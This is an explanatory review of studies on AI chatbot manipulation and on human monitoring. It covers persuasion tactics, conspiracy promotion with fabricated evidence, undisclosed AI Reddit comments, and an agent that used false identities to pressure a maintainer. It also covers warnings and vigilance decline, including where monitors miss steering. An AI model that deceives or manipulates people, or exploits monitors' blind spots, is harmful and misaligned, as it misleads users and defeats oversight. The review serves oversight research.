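On public policy, 30.3% of Gemini's responses contained at least one of eight manipulative tactics when the researchers asked it to use them, compared with 8.8% when they only gave it a goal. The most common were appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and attacks on other groups. The researchers did not count tactics in the other two subjects.

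More than tripling the number of manipulative responses did not come close to tripling their influence. The table shows the percentage of people who switched sides, among those who initially opposed the position they heard. These percentages are calculated from the paper's counts and odds ratios.

| Subject | Cards | Gemini with a goal | Gemini with a goal and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 35% | 62% | 65% |
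| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Health supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% |

The two versions of Gemini differed significantly only on health. On investment and public policy, Gemini with only a goal moved many more people than the cards did. Sabour and colleagues similarly found that tactics added little. Some of this influence may have been legitimate. For example, a conversation about two investment funds might help someone understand them, while the cards couldn't answer questions.

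In the policy conversations, people were less likely to adopt Gemini's position when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so when it attacked other groups or cast doubt on sources around the person. These correlations don't establish causation. Appeals to fear or guilt may put people off, but Gemini may also have appealed to fear when someone was already resisting.

The studies did not directly measure whether people noticed the manipulation. The closest measure was a rating, from 1 to 5, of whether the chatbot gave "a balanced and objective perspective". In the policy conversations, the average was 3.70 for the version with only a goal and 3.50 for the version with tactics. Both had instructions to argue one side, so an accurate observer should have rated both low. In the health conversations, the averages were 2.48 and 2.64. Those participants also found the chatbot repetitive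 and less helpful, so it is hard to tell whether they noticed the one-sidedness or were just unimpressed.

Recognising the tactics is also difficult for people outside the conversation. Akbulut and colleagues used a language model to count them. Its labels were right about 95% of the time on clear examples, but they matched human labels only 57% of the time on a harder set made up largely of borderline cases. When experts in persuasion and deception labelled a small sample of the harder set, they agreed with lay people no better than chance. A monitor who looks for manipulative wording will therefore find many cases with no settled answer. A chatbot can also change people's minds while rarely using such wording.

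### Arguing for conspiracy theories

Conspiracy theories offer a clearer test because most are false, so a chatbot that promotes them usually has to mislead. In Costello, Pelrine and colleagues' *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a chatbot. The researchers told the chatbot to argue either for or against the theory and allowed it to lie.

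In the first experiment, 1,092 people talked with a version of GPT-4o whose safeguards the researchers had removed. On a scale from 0 to 100, belief rose by 13.6 points when the chatbot argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. The ordinary version of GPT-4o produced similar changes in a second experiment. One participant in that experiment went from 49% to 99% confident that the government used aircraft trails to control behaviour after the chatbot supplied fabricated evidence.

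Participants gave the misleading chatbot better ratings than the one that was arguing for the truth:

| Rating in the first experiment | Argued for the theory | Argued against it |
|---|---|---|
| New information (1 to 10) | 6.15 | 5.14 |
| Strength of arguments (1 to 5) | 4.11 | 3.84 |
| Collaborative (−2 to 2) | 0.83 | 0.41 |
| Biased (−2 to 2) | 0.14 | 0.19 |

The difference in perceived bias was not statistically significant. Yet an AI fact-checker classed 26.5% of the misleading chatbot's relevant claims as clearly false, or roughly three in an average conversation, compared with 11.8% for the other chatbot. Participants also trusted AI more after talking with either chatbot, and the increase was larger after the misleading one.

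The researchers asked people how biased the chatbot seemed, not whether it had lied, so these ratings don't test whether people can detect lies. Costello and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for the difference in tone. The participants had chosen theories they found partly credible, so the honest chatbot had to challenge their judgement while the misleading one could agree with it. A monitor who took friendliness or agreement as a sign of honesty would have picked the misleading chatbot as the honest one.

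Participants gave up the false beliefs fairly easily once they were corrected. After the first experiment, the researchers told them that the chatbot had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to below its starting level. The participant whose belief about aircraft trails had reached 99% finished at 10%. But the researchers already knew that the chatbot had lied and which claims were false. Outside an experiment, someone would have to discover that first.

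In a third experiment, researchers told the ordinary GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. The share of clearly false claims in favour of the theories fell to 5.9%, and the increase in belief shrank to 4.6 points. The remaining effect may have come partly from the false claims that were left and partly from true but misleading ones. Fact-checking would catch the false claims but might miss the misleading ones.

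Model safeguards can also prevent this kind of steering, though perhaps only on certain subjects. GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote conspiracy theories, but when asked to push a product in the bookshop, it was about as persuasive as the other four models.

### Undisclosed AI comments on Reddit

All these participants knew that they were talking to an AI system or taking part in a study. Researchers at the University of Zurich ran an experiment on people who knew neither. Between late 2024 and early 2025, the researchers posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. They told the forum's moderators only afterwards, and the moderators made the experiment public in April 2025.

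The experiment had serious ethical faults. Members had not consented to take part, and the forum's rules prohibited undisclosed AI comments. The AI wrote some comments as invented people, including a rape victim and a trauma counsellor. For some replies, a language model first guessed personal details such as the member's age, gender and politics from their earlier posts. By contrast, the shoppers in the e-book study had agreed in advance to research involving deception. After the protests, the Zurich team decided not to publish its results formally.

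The team's draft paper reported that the AI comments changed people's minds several times as often as human comments did, and that members never raised concerns that AI might have written them. This is useful evidence that AI comments can pass as human in an ordinary discussion. The setting was also more realistic than laboratory studies, because members were arguing about opinions they had chosen to post and had no experimenter to please.

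It is much weaker evidence that nobody noticed. The researchers didn't ask members what they suspected, and someone who doubted a comment could have ignored it. The forum also discourages members from accusing each other of arguing in bad faith, which would have kept some from voicing their suspicions. Nobody counted how often members wrongly suspected human commenters, so the false-alarm rate is unknown. A member could also have correctly identified the author as an AI system but still believed its invented life story, or mistaken it for a person but recognized the argument as manipulative.

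### Why people miss it

The persuading chatbot in the bookshop promoted sponsored books mostly by describing them differently from the others. Salvi and colleagues found that it wrote about 67 more words for a sponsored book and was far more likely to connect that book to the shopper's tastes. It rarely told outright lies about the books, so a shopper who checked each description for false statements would usually have found none.

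The shopper could see how the chatbot described a sponsored thriller, but couldn't compare that with how it would have described the same book without a sponsor, which would have exposed the steering. This was still a relatively easy case, because the rejected books stayed on the screen. When a chatbot leaves out an option or a counterargument, the person has to know about it already to notice that it is missing. Someone who reviews many conversations has an advantage because they can check whether the chatbot praises the same book only when it is sponsored. The researchers detected the pattern by comparing descriptions across more than 1,200 conversations, and they had a record of which books were sponsored.

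Steering is also hard to separate from the help that comes with it. Shoppers rated their experience with the persuading chatbot at 4.16 out of 5, the same as with the neutral one and higher than the 3.85 for the search page. One of the techniques associated with choosing a sponsored book was connecting the book to the shopper's interests, which a good bookseller also does. The shoppers were no less confident that their book suited them, and they probably would not have discovered by reading it later that they would have preferred another.

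People may also look for the wrong signs. The two techniques most strongly associated with choosing a sponsored book were adding caveats to the alternatives and describing them flatly. The chatbot also used plenty of excessive praise, which is the obvious thing to watch for in a sales pitch. It chose its own techniques in each conversation, so these associations don't prove that the techniques caused the choices. When instructed to be subtle, the chatbot almost stopped using flat descriptions but kept many of the caveats. Shoppers can easily mistake a caveat for candour, particularly if they don't notice that the sponsored book has none.

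## Whether warnings help people notice or resist

Warning people is the obvious remedy if they miss steering because nothing prompts them to look for it. In three experiments from 2026, at least one kind of warning weakened a chatbot's influence on the people talking with it. The warnings did less to make people flag or challenge the chatbot, and the results don't show whether warned people also began to reject good advice.

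### A cartoon dog that barks at manipulation

Poonsiriwong and colleagues designed their trip-planning experiment mainly to test warnings. They built AI Watchdog, a cartoon dog that sits beside the chat window. A separate language model checked each exchange for the five dark patterns. When it detected one, the dog barked, named the suspected tactic and asked a question to make the person reconsider, but it never told them what to choose.

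The researchers divided the 150 participants into five groups of 30. One group had no help. Two groups read a briefing on the tactics before they started, and one of these also wrote an example of a manipulative message. The other two groups had no briefing but saw the dog's warnings during the chat. One could dismiss each warning, while the other had to write a reply to the warning before continuing.

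| Group | Scripted turns flagged | Steered suggestions followed |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 3.7% | 71.7% |
| Briefing | 10.0% | 60.0% |
| Briefing and writing exercise | 10.7% | 59.3% |
| Dismissable warnings | 4.3% | 53.7% |
| Warnings that required a reply | 0.7% | 63.0% |

Only the dismissable warnings reduced compliance significantly, by 18 percentage points. A rough calculation from the paper's figures gives a 95% confidence interval of about 8 to 28 points. In the clearest example, the chatbot warmly recommended the lower-rated and more expensive of two real hotels. Half of the people with no help chose it, compared with 13% of those who saw dismissable warnings.

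The researchers had expected the required replies to work best, because making people stop and think has reduced overreliance on AI in some one-off decisions. They suggest that writing a reply may have used up attention that people needed for the chatbot's message. But the difference between the two kinds of warning could be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't show that required replies are worse. It also doesn't rule out that the briefings help. They reduced compliance by about 12 points, which narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple comparisons. With 30 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only fairly large effects.

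The dismissable warnings had almost no effect on flagging. Afterwards, participants rated how present dark patterns had been on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 3.12 with dismissable warnings and 3.51 with no help, which wasn't a significant difference either. This is odd, because the dog had barked about 13 times in 28 turns. People may have seen no reason to flag a message the dog had already barked at, but that wouldn't explain the low ratings. About a third of the barks came on turns with no scripted tactic, so some people may have decided the dog was unreliable and still become a little more careful.

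The tactic mattered too. Participants rarely flagged flattery and followed 77.0% of the suggestions that came with it. When the chatbot favoured one brand, they followed its suggestions only 29.3% of the time, perhaps because they had two named options to compare. All these choices were hypothetical, so participants didn't have to pay for or stay in the worse hotel.

### Telling people what the chatbot is trying to do

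Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure users know they are talking to an AI. In the week before the rule took effect, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested whether knowing this protects people from persuasion (*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 2026).

In one study, 1,500 adults in the United Kingdom each gave their views on one of 60 policies, then discussed it with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. The chatbot was instructed to win support for the policy with facts and evidence, without revealing this goal. All participants were told that the conversation was outreach from a campaign promoting the policy. One group was told nothing more. A second group saw a card and a banner stating that the chatbot was an AI system. The third group's card also stated that the chatbot had been instructed to change their opinion and to hide this, named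 the position it would argue for, and quoted the instructions.

Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 with no label, 13.1 points with the AI label and 6.3 points with the full disclosure. After adjusting for people's starting views, the researchers estimate that the disclosure reduced the shift by 6.8 points (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 9.2) compared with no label. The AI label had no practical effect, and the researchers could rule out a change of more than 3.7 points in either direction. In the group without a label, 98% already knew they had talked with a chatbot, so the label added almost no new information.

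Unlike the barking dog, the full disclosure also made people somewhat more aware of what was happening. They argued back more in their heads, and 15.5% explicitly disagreed in the chat, compared with 7.1% of those who saw no label. Average agreement that the chatbot had "tried to manipulate me" rose from about 2.6 to 3.2 out of 7, still below the middle of the scale, even though the card had quoted an instruction to conceal the chatbot's goal. Some people may have thought that an argument based on facts wasn't manipulation.

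People with no label also tended to agree that the chatbot was trying to influence them (about 4.6 out of 7), but it still changed their views. Even after people had read the chatbot's instructions, about half of the effect remained. Some of that shift may be reasonable, because a person who learns something true about a policy may have good reason to support it more. The reduction therefore has a possible drawback, since the disclosure may have led some people to dismiss sound arguments along with weak ones.

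Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested the disclosure as a whole, so it is unclear whether its effect came from the stated aim, the method or the instruction to hide the aim. They used one model and one style of persuasion, and chose policies on which chatbots had been fairly persuasive in earlier research. About a fifth of the people who saw the full disclosure didn't correctly recall it afterwards, and people who saw such a card every day might pay it even less attention. The disclosure also depends on the company or campaign behind the chatbot describing its aim honestly, and a manipulator has good reason not to.

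### Pointing out each tactic as it happens

Smith and colleagues tested a more detailed warning and found a larger reduction. They recruited 488 people in the United States to seek advice from a chatbot running on Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. Participants picked one from a short list of topics they felt least sure about. The chatbot then tried to lead them to a harmful belief without admitting it. For instance, it could push someone who asked about managing money toward high-risk decisions.

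After the chatbot's third reply, about half of the participants saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, the researchers' interface, DISARM, put a small tag under every manipulative reply. When participants clicked the reply, DISARM highlighted the relevant phrase, named the tactic, and explained how it might work on the reader and what hidden aim it might serve.

Participants moved 15.3 points out of 100 toward the harmful belief without the interface and 3.3 points with it, a 78% reduction. After adjusting for topic, the estimated difference was 12.1 points (95% confidence interval 7.9 to 16.3). On a scale from 1 to 7, warned participants also rated the chatbot as less well-intentioned (3.51 instead of 5.02) and its advice as more biased (5.55 instead of 4.30). Their willingness to act on the advice fell too, but by less than their opinion of the chatbot's ethics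 and intentions.

Few of them challenged the chatbot's motives. The researchers classified all 1,927 messages that warned participants sent:

| What the message did | Share of messages |
|---|---|
| Went along without resisting | 40.5% |
| Disputed the content of the advice | 28.4% |
| Tried to redirect the chatbot, or declined a request | 24.0% |
| Expressed disbelief, discomfort or anger | 7.0% |
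| Confronted the chatbot about its motives | 4.6% |

Some messages fit more than one category. People who went along more often tended to move further toward the harmful belief (correlation 0.28). Those who were harder to persuade in the first place may have argued more, so this doesn't show that arguing protects people.

The 78% figure is probably close to the best case for warnings of this kind, because DISARM displayed the tactic and hidden aim that the chatbot had planned before each reply, which a real tool could not see. When two of the researchers labelled the tactics in 100 replies from the text alone, they agreed only moderately, and a language model's labels hardly matched theirs. AI Watchdog did work from text, and its alerts agreed with the script on about 80% of turns, but it covered only five tactics, all rather blatant. DISARM covered 17, and the researchers had deliberately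 made the chatbot subtle.

Participants may also have reported a smaller change of mind because the interface had just told them which way the chatbot was pushing. The experiment covered a single conversation, and it didn't test the notice, the tags and the explanations separately.

### Why "Sponsored" labels did so little

In the bookshop experiment by Salvi and colleagues, a warning and "Sponsored" labels reduced choices of sponsored books by only 5.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Persuasion had raised those choices by about 34 points, so the warning and labels removed about a sixth of its effect, while the disclosure in the policy experiment removed about half. But the warning and labels may have worked nearly as well as the disclosure, because the confidence interval extends to a 15-point drop, which would be 44% of persuasion's effect.

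If the difference is real, it may lie in how much each warning explained. A "Sponsored" label identifies a product but leaves the shopper to work out that the description next to it may be slanted. The policy card quoted the chatbot's instructions, and DISARM highlighted the manipulative phrase. Shoppers also see "Sponsored" labels constantly and may have learned to ignore them. A lack of new information explains why the AI label failed in the policy experiment, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the warning did tell shoppers that the chatbot would promote certain books.

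People also need another basis for choosing once they distrust the chatbot. In the policy and DISARM experiments, participants had stated their own view beforehand and could keep it. Shoppers facing thousands of unfamiliar books had no such view, and knowing that the chatbot was biased wouldn't tell them which book was better. The hotel choice fits this explanation, since participants could look up both hotels' ratings and prices, and dismissable warnings had a large effect. Nobody has yet tested these explanations against each other. Researchers could do so by showing bookshop customers the chatbot's full instructions, or by giving them independent reviews.

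### Expert persuaders are not expert monitors

In the largest recent study of AI and expert persuaders, the experts competed with AI systems to persuade other people. The results were discouraging for the experts, but the study didn't test whether a professional understanding of persuasion helps people resist it without warnings, because nobody tried to persuade the experts.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations. The 6,923 people they tried to persuade discussed a British policy or a charity by text, and the researchers didn't tell them whether their partner was a human or an AI system. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, and professional canvassers from a fundraising firm. The debaters chose the policies, had paid time to research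 them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

The debaters moved people's views by 8.3 points out of 100, compared with a chat about a non-political subject. The AI systems moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did and 5.9 points more than the canvassers did. When participants could give away part of a £1 bonus, talking with the AI system also raised the average donation to Save the Children by about 21p, compared with about 7p for talking with a canvasser.

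Much of the advantage seems to come from the quantity of information. The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. In one experiment, the researchers limited some of the AI systems to roughly the debaters' length and speed. Those systems made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims also correlated closely with how far people's views shifted. But the limit changed both length and speed, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the claims.

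The accuracy of a persuader's claims mattered less than their number, and the people hearing them judged accuracy poorly. The share of claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether people felt their partner had "lied or made things up" (a correlation of 0.05). This is the study's most direct evidence about detection, and it comes from ordinary participants who had not been trained or told to check anything.

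When the researchers followed up five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect on people's views had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This is somewhat reassuring for political opinions, but less so for a monitor who approves an action, because the persuasion only has to last until the approval.

Years of taking arguments apart may make a debater unusually hard to persuade, or overconfident and easier to persuade than most. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't measure this. To learn how resistant trained monitors are, researchers would have to reverse the roles and have an AI system argue for something the monitors ought to refuse. The results do suggest limiting how much a system can write when it makes its case, a precaution that wouldn't depend on anyone noticing manipulation. The limited AI systems were about 4 points less persuasive than the unlimited ones. But a short explanation might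 leave out facts the monitor needs, so this would have to be tested too.

### What a count of flags leaves out

Counting flags or accusations can be a misleading way to judge whether warnings help people resist manipulation. In AI Watchdog, dismissable warnings reduced compliance by a quarter but barely changed how often people flagged. In DISARM, warnings prevented most of the change in belief, even though confrontations were rare in the transcripts. More flagging didn't necessarily mean more resistance either, since people who were better at recognising misinformation flagged a little more but complied about as often as everyone else.

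A refusal can protect people even when nobody detects the deception. In tests that the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, reported in August 2026, an AI agent used false identities to press the maintainer of a shared piece of software to accept some code. The maintainer, who decides which changes go into the software, refused, which kept the code out. A maintainer who rejected the code as unnecessary, without doubting the identities, would have protected the project equally well, but would have had no deception to report, so the next maintainer would have had no warning.

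Compliance is also an incomplete measure, because people can reduce it by refusing everything. With AI Watchdog, the share of steered suggestions that people didn't follow rose from 28.3% to 46.3%. These shares can be treated as hit rates, but the compliance figures don't include the matching false-alarm rate, which is the share of harmless suggestions that people turned down. If people without warnings turned down 10% of harmless suggestions, for example, their d′ would be about 0.7. If that 10% stayed the same with warnings, d′ would rise to about 1.2, meaning that people had become better at telling good suggestions from bad. But if people with warnings turned down more than about 21% of harmless suggestions, d′ would be lower than before, and the warnings would only have made people warier. The conversations included choices on harmless turns, so a larger version of the experiment could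 measure the false-alarm rate directly.

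## How attention changes during a long watch

Participants in these experiments talked with a chatbot for one short session, so the warnings only had to work for a few minutes. A professional monitor may read transcripts or watch an AI agent for hours, and short sessions can't show how detection changes over that time. The evidence on long watches comes from laboratory tasks, radar, baggage screening and radiology. Psychologists call the decline in detection during a continuous watch the vigilance decrement.

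### Mackworth's clock test

During the Second World War, British aircrews on long flights over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for blips from German submarines. They missed more blips as the watch went on, even though they were extensively trained and had an obvious reason to do well. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem, and he built a laboratory version of the task, which he published in 1948.

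In the test Shalev describes in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, observers watched a six-inch pointer move around a plain white surface like a clock hand. The pointer moved one step every second but occasionally skipped a step, and the observers had to report each skip. Shalev gives the rate as 12 skips in 20 minutes, while io9's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock* gives about 12 per half-hour, so only about one step in every 100 to 150 was a skip.

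Detection fell by about 10% after the first half-hour of a two-hour session and then declined more gradually, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a book chapter published by the US National Academies. Observers who rested for half an hour after the first 30 minutes recovered fully.

Mackworth also tried having observers listen for a telephone message while they watched. This made them worse overall, but they improved sharply when the only message came after an hour and encouraged them to try harder. It is hard to say why the call helped, because it was both an encouragement and an interruption. In another variation, a second display showed an aircraft entering a supposed danger zone, and observers were told to be especially alert when this happened. This made no difference.

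Later experiments confirmed the early drop, though its size varied widely. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, combined 37 studies that used simple visual signals and found that detection fell by 10 percentage points on average. Half the loss came within 15 minutes and nearly all within 35. Most of the studies hadn't properly measured how well people could detect the signals before the watch, so Teichner used the best score from the first half-hour as the starting level. This probably exaggerates the decline somewhat, since a person's best score is partly luck.

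The smooth curve is also an average over many people. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* that individuals rarely follow it closely. A supervisor therefore can't assume that a particular monitor will be reliable for the first 15 minutes and unreliable after 35.

### What actually declines

A hypothetical monitor catches 84% of real cases at the start of a watch and flags 2.3% of harmless ones. An hour later, they catch 69% of real cases. The table shows three changes that could each explain the drop.

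| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Calculated d′ | Calculated c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the watch | 84% | 2.3% | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| Later, with a stricter criterion | 69% | 0.6% | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Later, with poorer discrimination | 69% | 6.7% | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Later, with attention elsewhere for 18% of cases | 69% | 1.9% | 2.6 | 0.8 |

With a stricter criterion (c), the monitor misses 15 more real cases in every 100, but false alarms fall from 23 to 6 in every 1,000 harmless cases. If the monitor's discrimination is poorer and c stays the same, misses and false alarms both increase.

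The last row describes lapses, in which the monitor looks away or daydreams and doesn't process the case. The monitor performs as well as ever when paying attention. But the formulas are valid only if the monitor examined every case, so here they wrongly give lower discrimination and a stricter criterion.

Researchers have disagreed about which of these happens since they first applied signal detection theory to long watches. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, trace the dispute to 1963, when Broadbent and Gregory concluded that the criterion became stricter, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor concluded that discrimination got worse. In the 1970s, John Swets reviewed about 30 further studies and found that the criterion consistently became stricter. Discrimination (d′) fell much less often, and by about 20% when it did. In 1995, however, See and colleagues analysed 138 experimental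 conditions from 42 studies and found that discrimination declined in the vast majority.

Thomson and colleagues later argued that many of these declines in discrimination were artefacts. People in vigilance experiments often raise almost no false alarms, so when their criterion becomes stricter, their hit rate falls while their false-alarm rate stays near zero. The calculated d′ then falls even if their discrimination hasn't changed.

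To test this, Thomson and colleagues had people watch a series of words for the names of four-legged creatures. For some participants, the other words included creatures without four legs, which were easier to flag by mistake. Responses to the targets and these lures showed that participants became less willing to report a target over time, but no worse at telling targets from lures. Fraulini and colleagues disputed both the method and the argument, and Klein and Feltmate agree with them that Thomson and colleagues ignored much of the earlier research.

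A newer method varies how obvious the signals are. This helps to separate lapses from poor discrimination, because an attentive person should almost never miss an obvious signal. The first study to use the method found evidence of all three changes. When other researchers applied it to a much larger dataset, lapses accounted for what had looked like a loss of discrimination.

The best-supported change is therefore a stricter criterion, and lapses are probably common. It is less certain that people become worse at telling signals from noise, although Klein and Feltmate think it would be a mistake to rule this out for every task.

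The criterion may become stricter because people start out expecting too many signals and adjust when few appear. Klein and Feltmate cite an analysis of 30 published studies that supports this explanation. If it is correct, the change is a sensible response to experience, even though it leads to more misses.

### Tired, bored or losing control

Overload theories attribute the decline to limited mental resources that a demanding watch uses up faster than the person can restore them. Underload theories attribute it to monotony, which leads people to do the task mindlessly or drift into their own thoughts. Making the task more demanding should therefore speed up the decline if people are running out of resources, but help if they are bored.

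Hemmerich and colleagues cite evidence for both theories. In some experiments, greater demands made the decline steeper, and lack of sleep made it worse. In others, people did worse on an undemanding task than when they had two things to do, or reported more stray thoughts as the session went on. One experiment found a marked decline under low and high mental loads but none under a moderate load. This would reconcile the theories, but the result has not always replicated.

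The effect of making a task harder depends on how researchers do it. Making the signals fainter tends to increase the decline in detection over time, while making them more varied can improve performance. Adding displays has had mixed effects. When Jerison had observers watch three displays at once, their performance declined from the first signal. Adams and his colleagues used between 6 and 36 sources, and detection barely declined over several hours, though observers missed many signals throughout.

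Thomson and colleagues have also proposed a resource-control theory. They suggest that a person's mental resources stay constant, but that the mind wanders by default and people gradually lose the control they need to keep their attention on the task. If this is right, people should also get worse at other tests of attentional control as their detection declines. One study found a small correlation between the two declines, but another found no decline in control.

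Motivation also affects performance. People may weigh the benefit of continuing to watch against the other things they could be doing or thinking about, without being aware of it. Offering a reward during a watch improves performance, but only briefly. Even a brief improvement is hard to explain with a simple theory of exhaustion, because an exhausted person shouldn't be able to recover just because a reward is offered. Defenders of the theory could reply that the brain keeps an energy reserve for short bursts of effort, but researchers have not yet tested this idea well.

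Klein and Feltmate doubt that any single theory will explain every vigilance decrement, and the mixed results support that doubt. Making a monitor's job easier may therefore be the wrong approach if it also makes the job duller.

### Which watches are hardest to sustain

The length of the signal makes a large difference to detection. Teichner describes an experiment by Baker in which the signal was a brief pause in a continuously moving clock hand. When the pauses lasted 0.8 seconds, detection declined by roughly the average amount for other tasks. When the pauses were shortest, it declined by a very large amount. In other experiments, detection improved as signals got longer, up to about four seconds.

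People also do worse when they have to check more events per minute, even if the proportion of real signals stays the same. Irregular timing makes the task harder too, because the observer has to watch continuously. If events arrive every two seconds, the observer can rest for a moment between them.

Memory load may matter as well, particularly when events come quickly. Parasuraman compared two listening tasks. In one, people listened for a tone hidden in a burst of noise, which didn't require them to remember a standard. In the other, every event was a tone, and they had to notice when one was slightly louder by comparing each one with a remembered standard. Discrimination declined only when people had to use the remembered standard and the sounds came quickly, at 30 a minute. In a later analysis, See and colleagues found declines across a much wider range of tasks, so this combination isn't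 necessary for a decline, but it is a plausible warning sign.

Letting people control the pace tends to help, as does enough practice to make detection automatic. In an experiment by Fisk and Schneider, people who had practised for several hundred trials performed steadily throughout the watch on tasks that had become automatic, but performance declined on tasks that still took deliberate effort.

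It is less clear how much real stakes help. The wartime radar crews had strong reasons to stay alert, and they still missed more submarines as a watch went on. Low stakes might explain some of the decline in laboratories, where nothing bad happens if a student misses a skip of the clock hand.

### Radiologists over a session

Radiology is a useful comparison because the readers are trained, the images are complicated and mistakes matter. *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time* (Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues, 2014) reanalysed six earlier studies in which experts read test images, combining two of them into one dataset. The table shows the change, in percentage points, from the beginning to the end of a session. Asterisks mark statistically significant changes.

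| Images read in one session | Change in hit rate | Change in false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 27 women's mammograms | +15* | −8* |
| 50 women's mammograms | −7 | −7 |
| 60 bone X-rays | −1 | −27* |
| 100 chest X-rays | −8* | −5 |
| 100 chest CT scans | −41* | −3 |

False alarms fell in every dataset, but significantly in only two. The hit rate rose in the shortest session and fell significantly in the two longest. Most of these results fit a stricter criterion, but the CT readers also seem to have increasingly missed nodules completely, rather than just becoming less confident about them. They gave their lowest possible rating to 10% of the scans with a nodule at the start of the session and 41% by the end.

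The CT readers also had the least control over their work. Each case contained 20 images that scrolled past at a fixed speed, and the researchers limited the time for each case. This fits the laboratory evidence on pacing but is only suggestive. The original researchers designed these studies to answer other questions, and in most of them they used only a few case orders, so harder cases could have come later. Between 41% and 76% of the cases were abnormal, far more than in ordinary screening.

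The best evidence from real clinical work is more encouraging. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) analysed 360 experts' readings of mammograms from 1,069,566 women in England. They counted how many women's mammograms each expert had read since last going 20 minutes without entering a decision. They could identify many of the missed cancers because the records included cancers that appeared within three years of screening.

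The experts recalled 4.66% of women for further tests at the start of a session, 3.69% at the 100th case and 3.24% at the 200th. Their cancer detection rate did not change significantly, and their overall accuracy improved, mainly because they raised fewer false alarms. They also got faster, averaging 74 seconds per case at the start and 55 seconds by the 200th.

The researchers checked whether the cases at the end of a session were simply easier. For about half of the women, two experts had read the same group of cases in opposite orders, and both called back fewer women as they went on. The same pattern appeared when the researchers compared sessions of similar length, so the decline was not just due to faster or less cautious experts choosing to work longer.

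The finding on missed cancers is less conclusive than the one on false alarms. The estimated odds of detecting a cancer fell by 0.2% for every five additional cases, with a 95% confidence interval from a 0.6% fall to a 0.08% rise. Over 200 cases, that is roughly an 8% fall in the odds, with an interval from a 21% fall to a 3% rise. The experts may have maintained their detection rate throughout, but a meaningful decline is also possible.

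A Norwegian study of 610,104 women did find a small decline. After 100 cases, experts detected 5% fewer cancers and raised 19% fewer false alarms. The English estimate is a fall in detection of about 4% over the same number of cases, so the two studies may disagree less than their conclusions suggest. In both countries, experts became more reluctant to recall women, and false alarms fell far more than cancer detection did.

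Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that the English experts started with a very low criterion and recalled many women who had only minimal signs of cancer. Becoming a little stricter would then remove many false alarms and miss few additional cancers. If the experts were already strict at the start, the same change would miss more cancers.

### Why reading at your own pace may be different

A mammogram stays on the screen until the radiologist makes a decision, so a ten-second lapse in attention may only delay the decision. A radar observer whose attention lapses for that long can permanently miss a blip. Radiologists can also slow down for a difficult image and usually choose when to take a break.

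Taylor-Phillips and colleagues cite a baggage-screening experiment that provides some support for this explanation. In it, 22 airport screeners controlled the timing of the X-ray images. They showed little evidence of a vigilance decrement when the workload was low or moderate, but one developed when it was high. Setting the pace may not help screeners much if they have too many bags to get through.

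Self-pacing also lets people speed up, which can be a problem. In the Norwegian study, faster reading accounted for an estimated 17% of the fall in cancers detected. The English experts also got faster, but they spent longer on each case overall, which may explain why speeding up did less harm.

The difference between live and self-paced watching is plausible, but it doesn't always hold. A wartime report found that radar operators got worse after 30 to 45 minutes, while a later study of 16 operators watching real air traffic mixed with simulated data found no decline. Radiologists and radar operators also differ in training, motivation and the images they look at, so the difference between them can't be attributed to pacing alone.

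### Reading AI transcripts and watching agents live

Reading saved transcripts is more like reading mammograms, while watching an agent work is more like watching radar. The table applies the task features to both jobs. These comparisons are inferences from other kinds of work, not findings from experiments with AI monitors.

| | Reading saved transcripts | Watching an agent live |
|---|---|---|
| How long the evidence stays visible | As long as the reader wants | Perhaps seconds, unless the display keeps a record |
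| Who sets the pace | The reader, within any quota | Mostly the agent |
| Timing of events | The reader opens the next case when ready | Often irregular |
| Memory load | The reader can scroll back | The monitor has to remember the task and earlier actions |
| Cost of a lapse | Rereading, if the reader notices the lapse | The action may already have taken effect |

A strict quota, like the one in the grading workshops by Faas and colleagues, could remove most of the advantages of transcripts, because a reader with only a few seconds for each transcript would have little real control over the pace. Readers may also fail to notice their own lapses in attention. They can reach the end of a long, polite conversation without realizing that they took in little of it.

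Some kinds of manipulation are hard to detect without relying heavily on memory, even in a saved transcript. Comparing a chatbot's descriptions of one product across many conversations is like comparing a tone with a remembered standard, the harder of Parasuraman's two tasks. Showing the relevant passages side by side would reduce the load on memory, but someone would first have to know which passages to compare.

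A stricter criterion could also do more harm in monitoring for AI manipulation than in mammography. In the bookshop experiment by Salvi and colleagues, 22.3% of shoppers noticed the persuading chatbot's bias. If people who were equally able to tell biased chatbots from unbiased ones became strict enough to halve their false alarms, only about 13% would report it. The English radiologists cut their recalls by about 30% with a much smaller estimated drop in cancers detected. Shoppers aren't trained monitors, but their results show how many more cases people can miss by becoming stricter when they are already poor at telling the cases apart.

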